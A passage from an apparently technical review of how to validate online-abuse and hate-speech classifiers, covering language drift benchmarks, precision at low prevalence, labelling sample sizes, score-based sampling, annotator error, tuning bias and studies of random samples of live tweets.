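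The comments were also poorly suited to measuring changes in English hate speech. They come from a dataset that Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) built from Reddit forums connected with Singapore for *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. In that dataset, 81% of the labelled comments are in Indonesian. Haber and colleagues machine-translated them into English for one experiment, and *Hatevolution* presumably used that translation, which may have replaced new slang with ordinary words. The labels mark attacks on any target. Only 9% of the attacks were aimed at a social group, so most were not hate speech in the usual sense.

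Most of the models were also newer than the comments. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, more than a year after the last comment, so none of its yearly scores test it on the future. GPT-3.5-turbo comes closest to such a test, because its training data stop in September 2021. By the same calculation, it caught about 94% of the hateful comments from 2021 and 93% of those from 2022, while it wrongly flagged 62% and 67% of the harmless ones. The difference between the two years is small.

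### Sentence pairs with new words

For their second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair had the same meaning, but one contained a word or phrase that had recently entered English, such as "doomscrolling" or "long covid". A reliable classifier should give both sentences the same label.

Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so for 9.4% and Perspective for 2.9%. Perspective also had the highest macro-F1 on the sentences, 0.71. A low rate of changes means little without a good F1 score, since a model that labels everything harmless never changes its label.

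The rates are hard to interpret because the experiment didn't compare the new words with familiar synonyms. Some models might change their answer almost as often if "film" replaced "movie". The new words were also mostly ordinary vocabulary rather than coded insults, so the experiment is more a test of whether unfamiliar words disrupt a classifier than of whether it recognises new forms of abuse.

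### Whether static benchmarks predict these results

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the models on four static benchmarks, which are fixed test sets that ignore date: HateCheck, HateXplain, DynaHate and the Implicit Hate Corpus. They compared these rankings with those from their two new tests using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. They report correlations between −0.31 and 0.19, and conclude that static benchmarks are unreliable guides to performance on changing language.

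All eight published 90% intervals include zero. The interval for HateCheck and the yearly test, for example, runs from −0.59 to 0.13. With only 20 models, these results cannot establish a negative relationship.

A more serious problem is that the published correlations do not match the published scores. Ranking the 20 models by the macro-F1 scores in the paper gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the yearly test and the four benchmarks. For macro-F1 on the sentence pairs, the correlations are 0.57 to 0.68. Under the paper's formula, all eight intervals now lie entirely above zero. The five models that came last in the yearly test were also all among the bottom seven on HateCheck. So the scores support nearly the opposite conclusion, that static benchmarks gave a fair idea of which models would do well.

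The clearest exceptions are the classifiers from *Learning from the Worst*, whose developers retrained them on posts that people had written to fool them. Between the first and fourth rounds of this adversarial training, their HateCheck scores rose sharply, but their average score on the yearly test barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.59, and their macro-F1 on the sentence pairs fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

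That is a useful warning about HateCheck scores but weaker evidence about adversarial training, because these classifiers had learned to flag hatred of groups, while most of the attacks in the yearly test targeted individuals. Even a classifier that had learned its task well would have missed many of them.

### What is missing for current models

None of these experiments tests a 2025 or 2026 model on abuse written after its training data ended. So they cannot show how quickly current language models become less accurate as abuse changes, or whether a written policy that explains new terms would be enough to prevent this.

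A word list in *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) could supply part of such a test. It contains 19 English words that have both a harmless and a derogatory sense, including "snowflake", "curry" and "karen". Franzese and colleagues started with 21,263 entries from existing lists of offensive words and kept those that appeared both in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They then had language models judge the remaining words, first as an early 20th-century linguist and then as a modern one, and looked for words on which the two judgments differed. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their selections, so the final list probably leaves out many suitable words.

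Franzese and colleagues have not yet used the list to test an abuse classifier. They suggest checking whether a moderation system wrongly flags "curry" in a recipe and whether it catches the same word used as an insult. This would show whether a classifier judges by the word alone, but not how fast it goes out of date. Their sources do not cover the years between 1964 and 2001, and the list gives no dates for when the words acquired their second meanings.

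A proper test would need posts from before and after a model's training cutoff, with the same people labelling all of them under the same rules. Researchers would also have to report recall and the false positive rate for each period, so that a change in the share of abuse would not be mistaken for a decline in the model's performance. An operator that keeps dated samples of comments from its own platform already has most of what this test requires.

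## The statistics of validating against rare abuse

A random sample of posts from a live platform contains very little abuse. Some scores are therefore lower than on a research dataset, even if the classifier works just as well. Other scores take a very large number of labels to measure.

### Precision at different rates of abuse

Let π be the prevalence and FPR the false positive rate. Out of N posts, πN are abusive, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its recall. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags a share of those equal to its FPR. Dividing the flagged abusive posts by all flagged posts gives

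Precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies this formula to 100,000 posts and a classifier with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1%.

| Prevalence | Abusive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 950 | 81% |
| 0.3% | 240 | 997 | 19% |

The classifier is the same in every row. At a prevalence of 0.3%, there are 332 harmless posts for each abusive one, so a 1% false positive rate produces four times as many false flags as correct ones. For half of the flagged posts to be abusive, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.24%.

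Because recall and FPR do not depend on prevalence, a developer can measure both on a set with plenty of abuse and then calculate precision for any prevalence, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains. The paper's hypothetical classifier, with a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%, would have a precision of 64% at a prevalence of 0.3%.

The calculation requires a good estimate of a very small FPR. If the 0.1% came from one false positive among 1,000 harmless posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.56%, and the precision from about 25% to 99%. The harmless posts in the set also have to resemble those on the site. Searching for slurs, for example, yields harmless posts that contain slurs. If the classifier flags these more often than ordinary conversation, the formula will underestimate its precision on the site.

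Average precision also falls as prevalence falls, because it averages precision over all levels of recall. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to predict the drop in precision at each level of recall. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give an example with 100 positive cases in which the number of negative cases changes but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Average precision is 0.918 with 100 negative cases and 0.463 with 1,900, while AUC is 0.934 both times.

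A classifier that scores 0.92 on a research dataset and 0.46 on live posts may therefore rank both equally well. To compare the two scores, a developer must calculate them at the same prevalence, for example by counting each harmless item in the balanced set 19 times. Any remaining difference comes from the posts or their labels.

McDermott and colleagues point out that a metric's value matters less than how it ranks models. For average precision, prevalence can change this ranking too, because mistakes among the items a model scores highest count for more when abuse is rarer. A developer who validates on data with far more abuse than the site has may therefore choose the wrong model.

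### How many labels a random sample needs

The margin of error for recall depends on how many abusive posts the sample contains. For a 95% confidence interval that extends d on either side of the estimate, the number needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × recall × (1 − recall) / d²

Estimating a recall near 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 abusive posts. Annotators would have to label about 230,000 random posts to find that many at a prevalence of 0.16%. One person labelling 100 an hour would need 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) is the source of that prevalence. Its random sample of Nigerian tweets contained 49 hateful ones, enough to estimate the same recall to within about 14 points.

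These figures are for recall over all abuse. To measure recall equally well for one form that makes up a tenth of the abuse, annotators would have to label ten times as many random posts, or 2.3 million.

Estimating prevalence takes fewer labels, but still many when abuse is rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calculates that estimating it to within 20% of its value requires labeling 865 random posts at a prevalence of 10%, 9,508 at 1% and 95,941 at 0.1%. Each of these samples would contain between 85 and 100 abusive posts. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) gives a similar rule of thumb of roughly 100 violating videos for YouTube.

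Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall when EU law requires them to report the accuracy of automated moderation. To show why, they applied a ten-keyword filter to 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

Measuring precision takes fairly little work because annotators only have to label a sample of the flagged posts. Measuring recall also requires estimating how much abuse the classifier missed, and that abuse is spread among all the posts it did not flag.

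### Sampling by score

Annotators find more abuse with the same effort if they label a larger share of the posts with high classifier scores. The analyst corrects for this uneven sampling by giving each labelled post a weight equal to 1 divided by its chance of selection. If annotators labelled one in five posts in a score band, each labelled post from that band counts as five.

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts and the classifier flags the 10,000 with the highest scores. The counts are invented.

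| Score band | Posts | Labelled | Found abusive | Weight | Estimated abusive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored (flagged) | 10,000 | 2,000 | 300 | 5 | 1,500 |
| The rest (not flagged) | 990,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 198 | 396 |

The estimated recall is 1,500 out of 1,896, or 79%. If the annotators had found four abusive posts instead of two among the rest, the estimate would have been 65%.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the posts the classifier did not flag. The estimate of 1,500 abusive posts in the top band has a margin of error of about 140. In the lower band, a count of two is compatible with a true average from 0.24 to 7.2, or between about 50 and 1,430 missed posts. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 51% to 97%.

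A simple random sample of 7,000 posts would contain only about 13 abusive ones, yet it would measure recall about as well, because it would include more of the unflagged posts. The extra labels in the top band mainly improve the estimate of precision, which is 15% with a margin of error of 1.4 points, compared with about 8 points for the random sample.

Sampling by score therefore saves labels only if the analyst divides them sensibly. To estimate the total amount of abuse, the best number for each band is proportional to

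N × √(p × (1 − p))

where N is the number of posts in the band and p is the share of them that are abusive. In the example, this would put about 1,100 labels in the top band and 5,900 in the rest. The analyst does not know p in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend estimating it from a small pilot sample in each band. They also recommend using several bands with equal numbers of posts.

In their simulation on the news comments, the best designs needed up to 50% fewer labels than random sampling. On six Reddit forums they needed 15% to 42% fewer, even with a scoring classifier trained on a different forum. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but does not bias the estimate of prevalence, because people still label the sampled posts and the weights correct for how those posts were chosen.

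*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain on a different task, finding paragraphs about wages in notes on interviews with businesses. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range reduced the spread of the recall estimates to 0.014, from 0.034 under random sampling. The classifier found about 95% of the relevant paragraphs, so there were few misses to estimate.

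*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) favours importance sampling, in which each item has its own chance of selection, over dividing items into bands. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by their risk score. In a simulation where 0.5% of posts broke the rules, using the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. But an analyst can rely on the score too heavily. When the researchers raised it to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scored posts with enormous weights dominated each estimate.

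Liu warns that if past samples from a low-scoring band contained no violations, the estimated rate there is zero, and a formula based on that estimate allocates no further samples to the band. Any new form of abuse that the classifier scores low would then go undetected. Liu recommends drawing part of the sample, typically 10% to 50%, without regard to score.

The usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow when abuse is rare. If a sample happens to contain few violations, both the estimate and its standard error are too low. If it contains none in a band, the calculated standard error for that band is zero. For YouTube, Liu prefers a version of the Wilson interval, which allows for violations that the sample missed.

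### Forms of abuse that the sample misses

If a form of abuse makes up a share q of all posts, the chance that n random posts include no example of it is

(1 − q)^n

If a form of abuse makes up a fraction q of posts, a random sample needs about 3/q posts to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. Suppose 0.3% of posts are abusive and one abusive post in 100 uses a new coded insult. Then q is 0.003%, and annotators would need to label about 100,000 random posts. A random sample of 2,000 would miss the insult 94% of the time.

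Sampling by score makes this worse if the classifier does not recognise the form of abuse. Suppose 100 of the million posts in the earlier example contain the insult. The 2,000 labels in the top band would almost certainly include some of them if the classifier scored them all high, but if it scored them all low, the 5,000 labels from the remaining posts would include none about 60% of the time.

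A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of overall recall even though it may miss some forms of abuse, because on average it contains each form in its true proportion. But if a form is missing from the sample, the developer cannot see whether the classifier fails on it.

To find out how much live abuse the training set fails to cover, annotators can count the abusive posts in the random sample whose form is missing from the training set. This leaves the forms that are missing from the sample itself. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next abusive post will have a form not yet in the sample:

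Chance of a new form ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of abusive posts in the sample and f₁ is the number of forms that occur exactly once among them. If annotators sort 200 abusive posts into forms and 12 of the forms occur only once, the estimate is 6%.

If we draw 201 abusive posts at random, each is equally likely to come last. The last post has a new form only if that form occurs once among the 201. The chance of a new form is therefore the expected number of forms that occur once, divided by 201, and 12/200 is a close approximation.

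The estimate does not identify the missing forms or show whether the classifier would catch them. It also depends on how finely annotators divide abuse into forms. If they treat each new insult as a separate form, more forms will occur only once and the estimate will be higher than if they group insults by target.

Both formulas assume that each post is an independent draw from a fixed population. Abusive posts often come in bursts, such as when one user sends the same insult 50 times. The copies increase n but add no variety, so the Good-Turing estimate is too low. An analyst can reduce this problem by counting only one post per author or campaign.

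Baygin and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with invented brain-recording data from 30 people, each of whom contributes 20 short segments. A classifier correctly labels 97% of the segments when the same people appear in training and testing, but only 71% when it is tested on people who aren't in the training data. Developers of abuse classifiers can avoid inflating accuracy in this way by keeping all of an author's posts in either the training set or the test set.

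Drift breaks the assumption that the population stays the same. A form of abuse that first appears next month cannot be in a sample of today's posts, however large the sample is. The Good-Turing estimate does not account for such a form because it covers only forms that are rare now. Liu adds that people who upload bad videos may adapt to the classifier, which could make violations more common among videos it scores low.

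A fresh sample can still give a sound estimate when the classifier's scores are out of date, because the analyst knows each post's chance of selection. In another simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse at separating violations from harmless posts. The confidence interval became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. Estimates from old labels aren't protected in this way, so an operator has to keep sampling. If annotators reviewed 1,000 random posts a day, they would take 33 days on average to find the first example of the coded insult.

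### Labelling errors

When abuse is rare, even careful annotators can mislabel more harmless posts than there are abusive ones. Suppose 300 of 100,000 posts are abusive, and annotators recognise all 300 but wrongly label 0.5% of the harmless posts, about 499, as abusive. The measured prevalence is then 0.8% instead of 0.3%, and 62% of the posts labelled abusive are harmless.

These errors also distort measured recall, which rises the more the classifier shares the annotators' mistakes. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of the real abuse, or 240 posts. If it also flags 1% of the mislabelled harmless posts, it flags 245 of the 799 posts labelled abusive, and its measured recall is 31%. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators and flags half of the mislabelled posts, its measured recall is 61%.

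The prevalence can be corrected if the annotators' error rates are known. Let r be the share of abusive posts that they label abusive and f the share of harmless posts that they label abusive. Then

Measured prevalence = r × π + f × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Dobi and colleagues use:

π = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The result is very sensitive to f. If the analyst believes f is 0.4% when it is 0.5%, the corrected prevalence is 0.4% instead of 0.3%. Experts would have to recheck about 76,000 harmless posts to estimate f to within 0.05 percentage points. Missed abuse affects the prevalence estimate much less, because annotators who overlook 10% of the abuse lower the measured figure by only 10% of the true value.

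Another remedy is to have three people label each post and take the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two mislabel the same harmless post is

3f² − 2f³

With f at 0.5%, this is 0.0075%, so the 499 false labels fall to about seven. But the annotators' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some posts are ambiguous to everyone. If all three annotators mislabel one harmless post in 500, about 200 false labels remain.

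A majority vote can also make it harder to identify implicit abuse. If each annotator recognises 80% of a form of abuse, a majority of three with independent errors recognises 90%. But if each recognises only 40% of it, the majority recognises 35%. A classifier that correctly flags the other 65% will then appear to produce false positives.

Dobi and colleagues compared a single trained reviewer with a majority vote of three, using posts that experts had labelled. In one policy area, the majority's recall was 2.8 points higher and its false positive rate 1.3 points lower. They do not publish the single reviewer's recall, but it cannot have been above 92%, because a language model's recall was 8.2 points higher. If the reviewers' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have raised any recall between 60% and 92% by at least 4.8 points. The reviewers therefore probably shared many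 of their mistakes.

Rechecking is another way to remove false labels. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label each tweet, and their agreement was only moderate. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one of them had marked as hateful. This takes little work because few tweets need a second look, but it cannot recover hate speech that all three annotators missed.

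### Why repeated tuning makes a validation score too high

When a developer keeps the best-scoring of many models, that model's score is partly luck. How much the score overstates the model's performance depends on how many models the developer compared and how many abusive posts the validation set contains.

Suppose 50 models all have a true recall of 60% and the validation set has 370 abusive posts. The standard error of each model's measured recall is about 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores will on average be 2.25 standard errors above the truth, so the model chosen for that score will appear to have a recall of about 66%. With only 100 abusive posts, the figure rises to about 71%. This overestimate is therefore largest where abuse is rare and validation sets contain few examples of it.

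In practice, models trained on similar data make many of the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated and the bias is smaller. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the bias. Trying fewer models also helps, but only a little. With ten independent models, the highest score would still be about 1.5 standard errors too high.

Keeping the best of many prompts or training sets causes the same bias. Baygin and colleagues write that if a developer changes the model because of results on a reserved test set, that set has become development data and the developer needs a new test set. When data are scarce, they recommend nested cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside one part of the data to measure performance and uses the rest to train and choose a model. This reduces the bias from choosing, but it does not correct for an unrepresentative dataset.

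An operator with a steady supply of new posts can draw a fresh test sample after each round of tuning and use the old one for development. The main cost is labelling, which creates a strong temptation to reuse the old sample for testing.

Reuse is especially risky when the analyst sampled by score. In the earlier example, two missed posts represented an estimated 396. If a developer adjusted the model until it flagged those two, the estimated recall would rise from 79% to 100%, even if the model still missed all the others.

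## Measurements on random samples of live content

Researchers seldom test classifiers on random samples of live posts, because few of the posts they would pay to label are abusive. Manuel Tonneau of the University of Oxford and the World Bank is the first author of three studies that did, all using tweets. The studies distinguish hate speech from merely offensive posts, such as personal insults.

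### Nigerian tweets

For *NAIJAHATE*, Tonneau and colleagues collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria. They drew two random sets of 100 million tweets, one for training and one for testing, and took four much smaller samples from these sets for labelling. The annotators came from Nigeria's four largest ethnic groups, and three annotators labelled each tweet.

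| Sample | How the researchers drew it | Tweets | Hateful | Hateful tweets with no keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Search for 89 slurs and insults and the names of 12 communities | 1,607 | About a third | 7.5% |
| Active learning | 25 rounds of 100 tweets that the current classifier scored high | 2,405 | 25% | 72.5% |
| Top-scored | 200 high-scoring tweets from each of ten trained classifiers | 1,965 | 50% | 70.8% |
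| Random | No selection | 29,999 | 0.16% | 93.8% |

The first two samples were for training and the other two for testing. A keyword search would have found only three of the 49 hateful tweets in the random sample, even though the keyword list included words as common as "women" and "Muslims".

The next table gives average precision in percent. Each classifier's held-out posts come from the same dataset as its training examples. BERTweet and XLM-T are language models pretrained on general tweets, and NaijaXLM-T is a language model that the researchers pretrained further on their Nigerian tweets.

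| Model | Labelled training data | Held-out posts | Top-scored tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T | NaijaHate | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| BERTweet | NaijaHate | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| XLM-T | NaijaHate | 79.0 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| XLM-T | HateXplain (US English) | 84.2 | 51.8 | 0.6 |
| XLM-T | HERDPhobia (hatred of Fulani herdsmen) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| Perspective | Not public | – | 60.2 | 4.3 |

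The best classifiers scored 83% to 90% on the usual kinds of test set but only 34% on random tweets. The published margin of error on that 34% is about 4 points, which seems small for a sample with 49 hateful tweets.

Held-out scores were a poor guide to where the training data should come from. A developer who chose among the versions of XLM-T by these scores would have picked the one trained on HateXplain, which was almost useless on Nigerian tweets. For example, it gave very high hate scores to a Hausa greeting because one of the words is spelled like an antisemitic slur. Local training data did not guarantee good results either. HERDPhobia comes from Nigerian Twitter but covers hatred of only one group, and the classifier trained on it did poorly on other hate speech, such as misogyny.

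But the paper's 13 models fine-tuned on NaijaHate ranked in almost the same order on its held-out tweets as on the random ones. A set collected from the right platform, even with keywords and active learning, was therefore enough to choose the best model, though not to estimate how many false alarms that model would raise.

### How much of the fall comes from rarity

About 28% of the held-out tweets were hateful, compared with 0.16% of the random ones. Average precision drops when abuse is rarer, so its fall from 83% to 34% need not mean that the random tweets were harder to classify. Tonneau and colleagues suggest rarity as a possible reason but do not estimate how much of the fall it explains.

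By the paper's figures, moderators would find 60% of the hate speech if they reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores. In the random sample, that 1% is 300 tweets, of which about 29 are hateful, so the estimated precision is about 10%. At this cutoff, the classifier flags 60% of the hateful tweets and 0.9% of the others. With the same error rates on a set that was 28% hateful, its precision would be 96%.

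The paper also reports that reviewing 10% of tweets would find 76% of the hate speech, which gives a second point on the curve. Together, the two points imply that average precision on a set that was 28% hateful would be between about 70% and 94%. The score on the held-out tweets was 83%, well inside this range, so rarity alone could explain the fall. Other differences may have cancelled each other out, since hateful tweets without keywords are probably harder to detect, but ordinary conversation is easier to clear than harmless tweets full of slurs.

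At this cut-off, nine out of ten flagged tweets would be false alarms. No cut-off gave both precision and recall above 50%. The researchers conclude that the classifier should not remove tweets by itself, but that a small team could feasibly review 1% of Nigerian tweets, about 9,200 a day.

### Training on examples from the same platform

Tonneau and colleagues cut the keyword and active-learning samples to the same size and mix of classes to find out which kind of training example was more useful. Models trained on the active-learning examples had significantly higher average precision on the random tweets. The gains were especially large for models with no pretraining on African languages.

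The researchers attribute this to variety, because hateful tweets found by active learning used a wider range of words and usually contained no keyword. Correcting the classifier's false positives may also explain it, since their method picked tweets that the current classifier classified as hateful, and three quarters of these were not. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

This supports Vidgen and Derczynski's suggestion that developers could also train on live data, provided that they select it rather than sample it at random. A random sample of 2,405 Nigerian tweets would have contained about four hateful ones, too few to train on.

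Pretraining on unlabelled Nigerian tweets also helped. The researchers pretrained a version of NaijaXLM-T on 198 million of them, using the same design and number of tweets as XLM-T. After fine-tuning on the same labels, this version scored 33% on the random tweets, compared with 22.5% for XLM-T.

### One day of tweets in eight languages

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, extended the test to eight languages and to four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. They started with all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each language and country, or 240,000 in all, and three annotators labelled each tweet. On average 0.7% were hateful, with rates from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

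The researchers tested Perspective, the most downloaded open classifiers for each language, and two small language models. Across all of them, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck. These figures have different baselines. A classifier that ranked posts at random would score about 0.7% on the tweets but 69% on the English version of HateCheck, where 69% of the cases are hateful.

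The rarity of hate speech could again explain the gap between the academic datasets and the tweets. In most of the languages, reviewing the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would find 20% to 40% of the hate speech, and reviewing the highest-scoring 10% would find 70% to 90%. If English is typical, a classifier that found only 20% and 70% at those cutoffs would have an average precision of at least 56% on a set that was 31% hateful, the average for English research datasets. Perspective's actual average precision on the English datasets was 53%. The academic posts may have been harder to classify than the tweets, because keyword searches pick up harmless posts that resemble abuse.

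Rarity does not explain why the tests ranked the classifiers differently. The table gives average precision in percent.

| Language | Classifier | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | RoBERTuito | 72.6 | 87.0 | 8.2 |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9 | 96.0 | 34.1 |
| Indonesian | DeHateBERT | 90.2 | – | 3.5 |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5 | – | 11.1 |
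| English | *Learning from the Worst*, fourth round | 55.3 | 98.7 | 4.2 |
| English | BERTweet | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 |
| English | Perspective | 52.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |

In all three languages, a developer relying on the academic datasets would have chosen a classifier that did worse than Perspective on live tweets. The difference in Spanish is far larger than the margins of error. The margins overlap in English, but the three English classifiers ranked in the same order on a separate sample of tweets from the United States.

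This is direct evidence for validating on data from the platform itself. However, some of the open classifiers had probably trained on posts in the academic collections, which combined every public dataset the researchers could find in each language. That overlap would have raised those classifiers' academic scores, but it cannot explain the HateCheck result, where the English classifier with a nearly perfect score did worse on live tweets than one that scored 82%.

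The comparison is less fair to the two language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as its score. This score can take only four values, so many tweets tie in the ranking. Llama's 4.6% on the English tweets is therefore weak evidence about how well such models can rank hate speech.

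### Which errors appear on live tweets

Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were the largest problem that Tonneau and colleagues identified. They contain the same swear words as hate speech but were more common, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese. On average, they made up 32% of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, they outnumbered hate speech at the very top of the ranking.

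Other false alarms quoted hate speech to question it, or used wording close to a hateful statement. Some were replies, such as "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", that might have been hateful but could not be judged without the tweet they answered.

Among the hateful tweets that the best classifier failed to rank in the top 1%, attacks on political groups were overrepresented in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in 7. Political hate speech was common on Twitter that day, making up 66% of the hate speech in German, but few datasets covered it.

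To test whether a mismatch in targeted groups affects performance, the researchers compared the groups that academic datasets focus on with the groups that hateful tweets targeted. Classifiers did better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled examples had no significant relationship with performance. This suggests that covering the right targets helps more than collecting more of the same examples.

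However, the correlation is based on only 12 samples, and average precision rises with prevalence. India had the most hate speech and the highest average precision (43%), while Kenya had the least hate speech and one of the lower scores (9%). Some of the apparent benefit of covering the right targets may therefore come from differences in prevalence. A comparison at equal prevalence would separate the two effects.

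### The same day under Twitter's own rules

The measured rate of hate speech also depends on its definition. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day under the hateful conduct policy Twitter had at the time. For each of the same languages and countries, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with probability proportional to early engagement (the likes, replies, retweets and quotes received within about ten minutes). Of the 240,000 random tweets in the eight languages, 706 (0.29%) were hateful.

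That is less than half of HateDay's 0.7%, most likely because the 2026 audit defined hate speech more narrowly. HateDay included attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", and attacks based on occupation or social class. The audit counted only attacks on protected groups, defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender. Without political hate speech, HateDay's German rate would fall from 1.0% to 0.34%, much closer to the audit's 0.25%.

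The definition does not fully explain the Indian figures. Religious hate speech, which both studies cover, made up 41% of the hateful Indian tweets in HateDay, or about 0.7% of all its Indian tweets. The audit found only 0.56% of Indian tweets hateful for any reason. Its annotators may have applied the rules more strictly, or its first author, who rechecked every tweet that any annotator marked as hateful, may have overruled many of those labels.

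| Sample | Hateful, HateDay | Hateful, 2026 audit | Best average precision, HateDay | Best average precision, 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 0.56% | 43% | 28% |
| German | 1.0% | 0.25% | 19% | 12% |
| United States | 0.5% | 0.17% | 12% | 7% |
| English | 0.4% | 0.19% | 10% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 0.12% | 11% | 8% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 0.17% | 31% | 5% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 0.20% | 9% | 10% |

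The largest change was in Nigeria. The NaijaHate project's classifier scored highest there in HateDay, with 31%. The audit also tested this classifier, but the top score was Perspective's 5%, so the NaijaHate classifier cannot have scored higher than that. The change in prevalence alone cannot explain such a large drop. Tonneau and colleagues had suggested that the classifier did well in HateDay partly because HateDay's labelling guidelines drew on those used to label the classifier's training data. The audit's result fits that explanation, although each Nigerian sample contained only about 50 or 60 hateful tweets.

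Different labels on the same day's tweets changed the estimate of how much hate speech there was and, for Nigeria, the choice of classifier. An operator should therefore take both the posts and the labelling rules from the place where the classifier will run.

The audit also tested GPT-5.1, the newest model in any of these studies, by giving it a definition of hate speech and asking for a yes or no answer. Its recall was high, but its precision was very low. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it included "subtle or implicit negativity" as hate speech, while the annotators' definition required incitement to violence or a direct attack. The model also classified each tweet only once, so its result is a single pair of precision and recall values, with no threshold to adjust. It might have performed better with the platform's full policy and a graded score.

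### What good ranking means for human review

The best classifiers ranked hate speech high, although none could separate it cleanly. Tonneau and colleagues found that the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones. At a prevalence of 0.29%, moderators who reviewed that top 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in every 22.

Without a classifier, reviewers would have to check half of all tweets to find as much abuse, about 16 times as many. Even with the classifier, they would have to check 3.2% of a day's English tweets, or about 1.6 million. The audit assumes that three people review each tweet and that each person reviews 100 tweets an hour, so this would take about 6,100 people working eight hours a day.

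The researchers simulated a system that ranks tweets by both classifier score and early engagement. Two thirds of hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% accounted for 80% of the engagement. With the number of moderators that Twitter reported, reviewing tweets in this order would have prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hate speech, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, compared with 16.6% for finding 80% of the hateful tweets.

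The engagement results are probably optimistic. The simulation uses the first ten minutes of engagement to choose which tweets to review, then counts that same engagement as prevented. Real moderators could prevent only later engagement, which early engagement predicts imperfectly. On the other hand, having three people review every tweet is expensive, and many platforms use only one.

### What the Twitter samples leave out

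HateDay and the audit cover a single day on one platform, so that day's news could have affected who was targeted. The eight languages account for 54% of that day's original tweets and do not include Japanese, which accounts for another 21%. NaijaHate covers 16 years but only one country. None of the three can show how well a classifier would work on a forum with longer posts or different rules.

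Annotators in the audit saw only the text of each tweet, although 57% of the tweets in the language samples were replies. Some labels are therefore guesses about conversations the annotators could not read. The audit also does not cover hate speech in images.

The samples also lack anything that Twitter removed before collection. This probably matters little for HateDay and the audit, because their tweets were collected about ten minutes after posting. The NaijaHate tweets could be years old when the researchers collected them. Vidgen and Derczynski expected abusive posts to disappear faster than harmless ones, and overt abuse fastest, which would distort a sample collected that late.

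The audit found that 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared five months after posting, only about 2.6 points more than comparable tweets that were not hateful, and the difference was not statistically significant. Violent hate speech had disappeared no more often than other hate speech. Collecting tweets late would therefore have changed the mix only slightly on Twitter in 2022. On a platform that removes more hate speech, a sample of public posts could be much less representative, and only the operator could sample posts before removal.

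### Messages to AI systems

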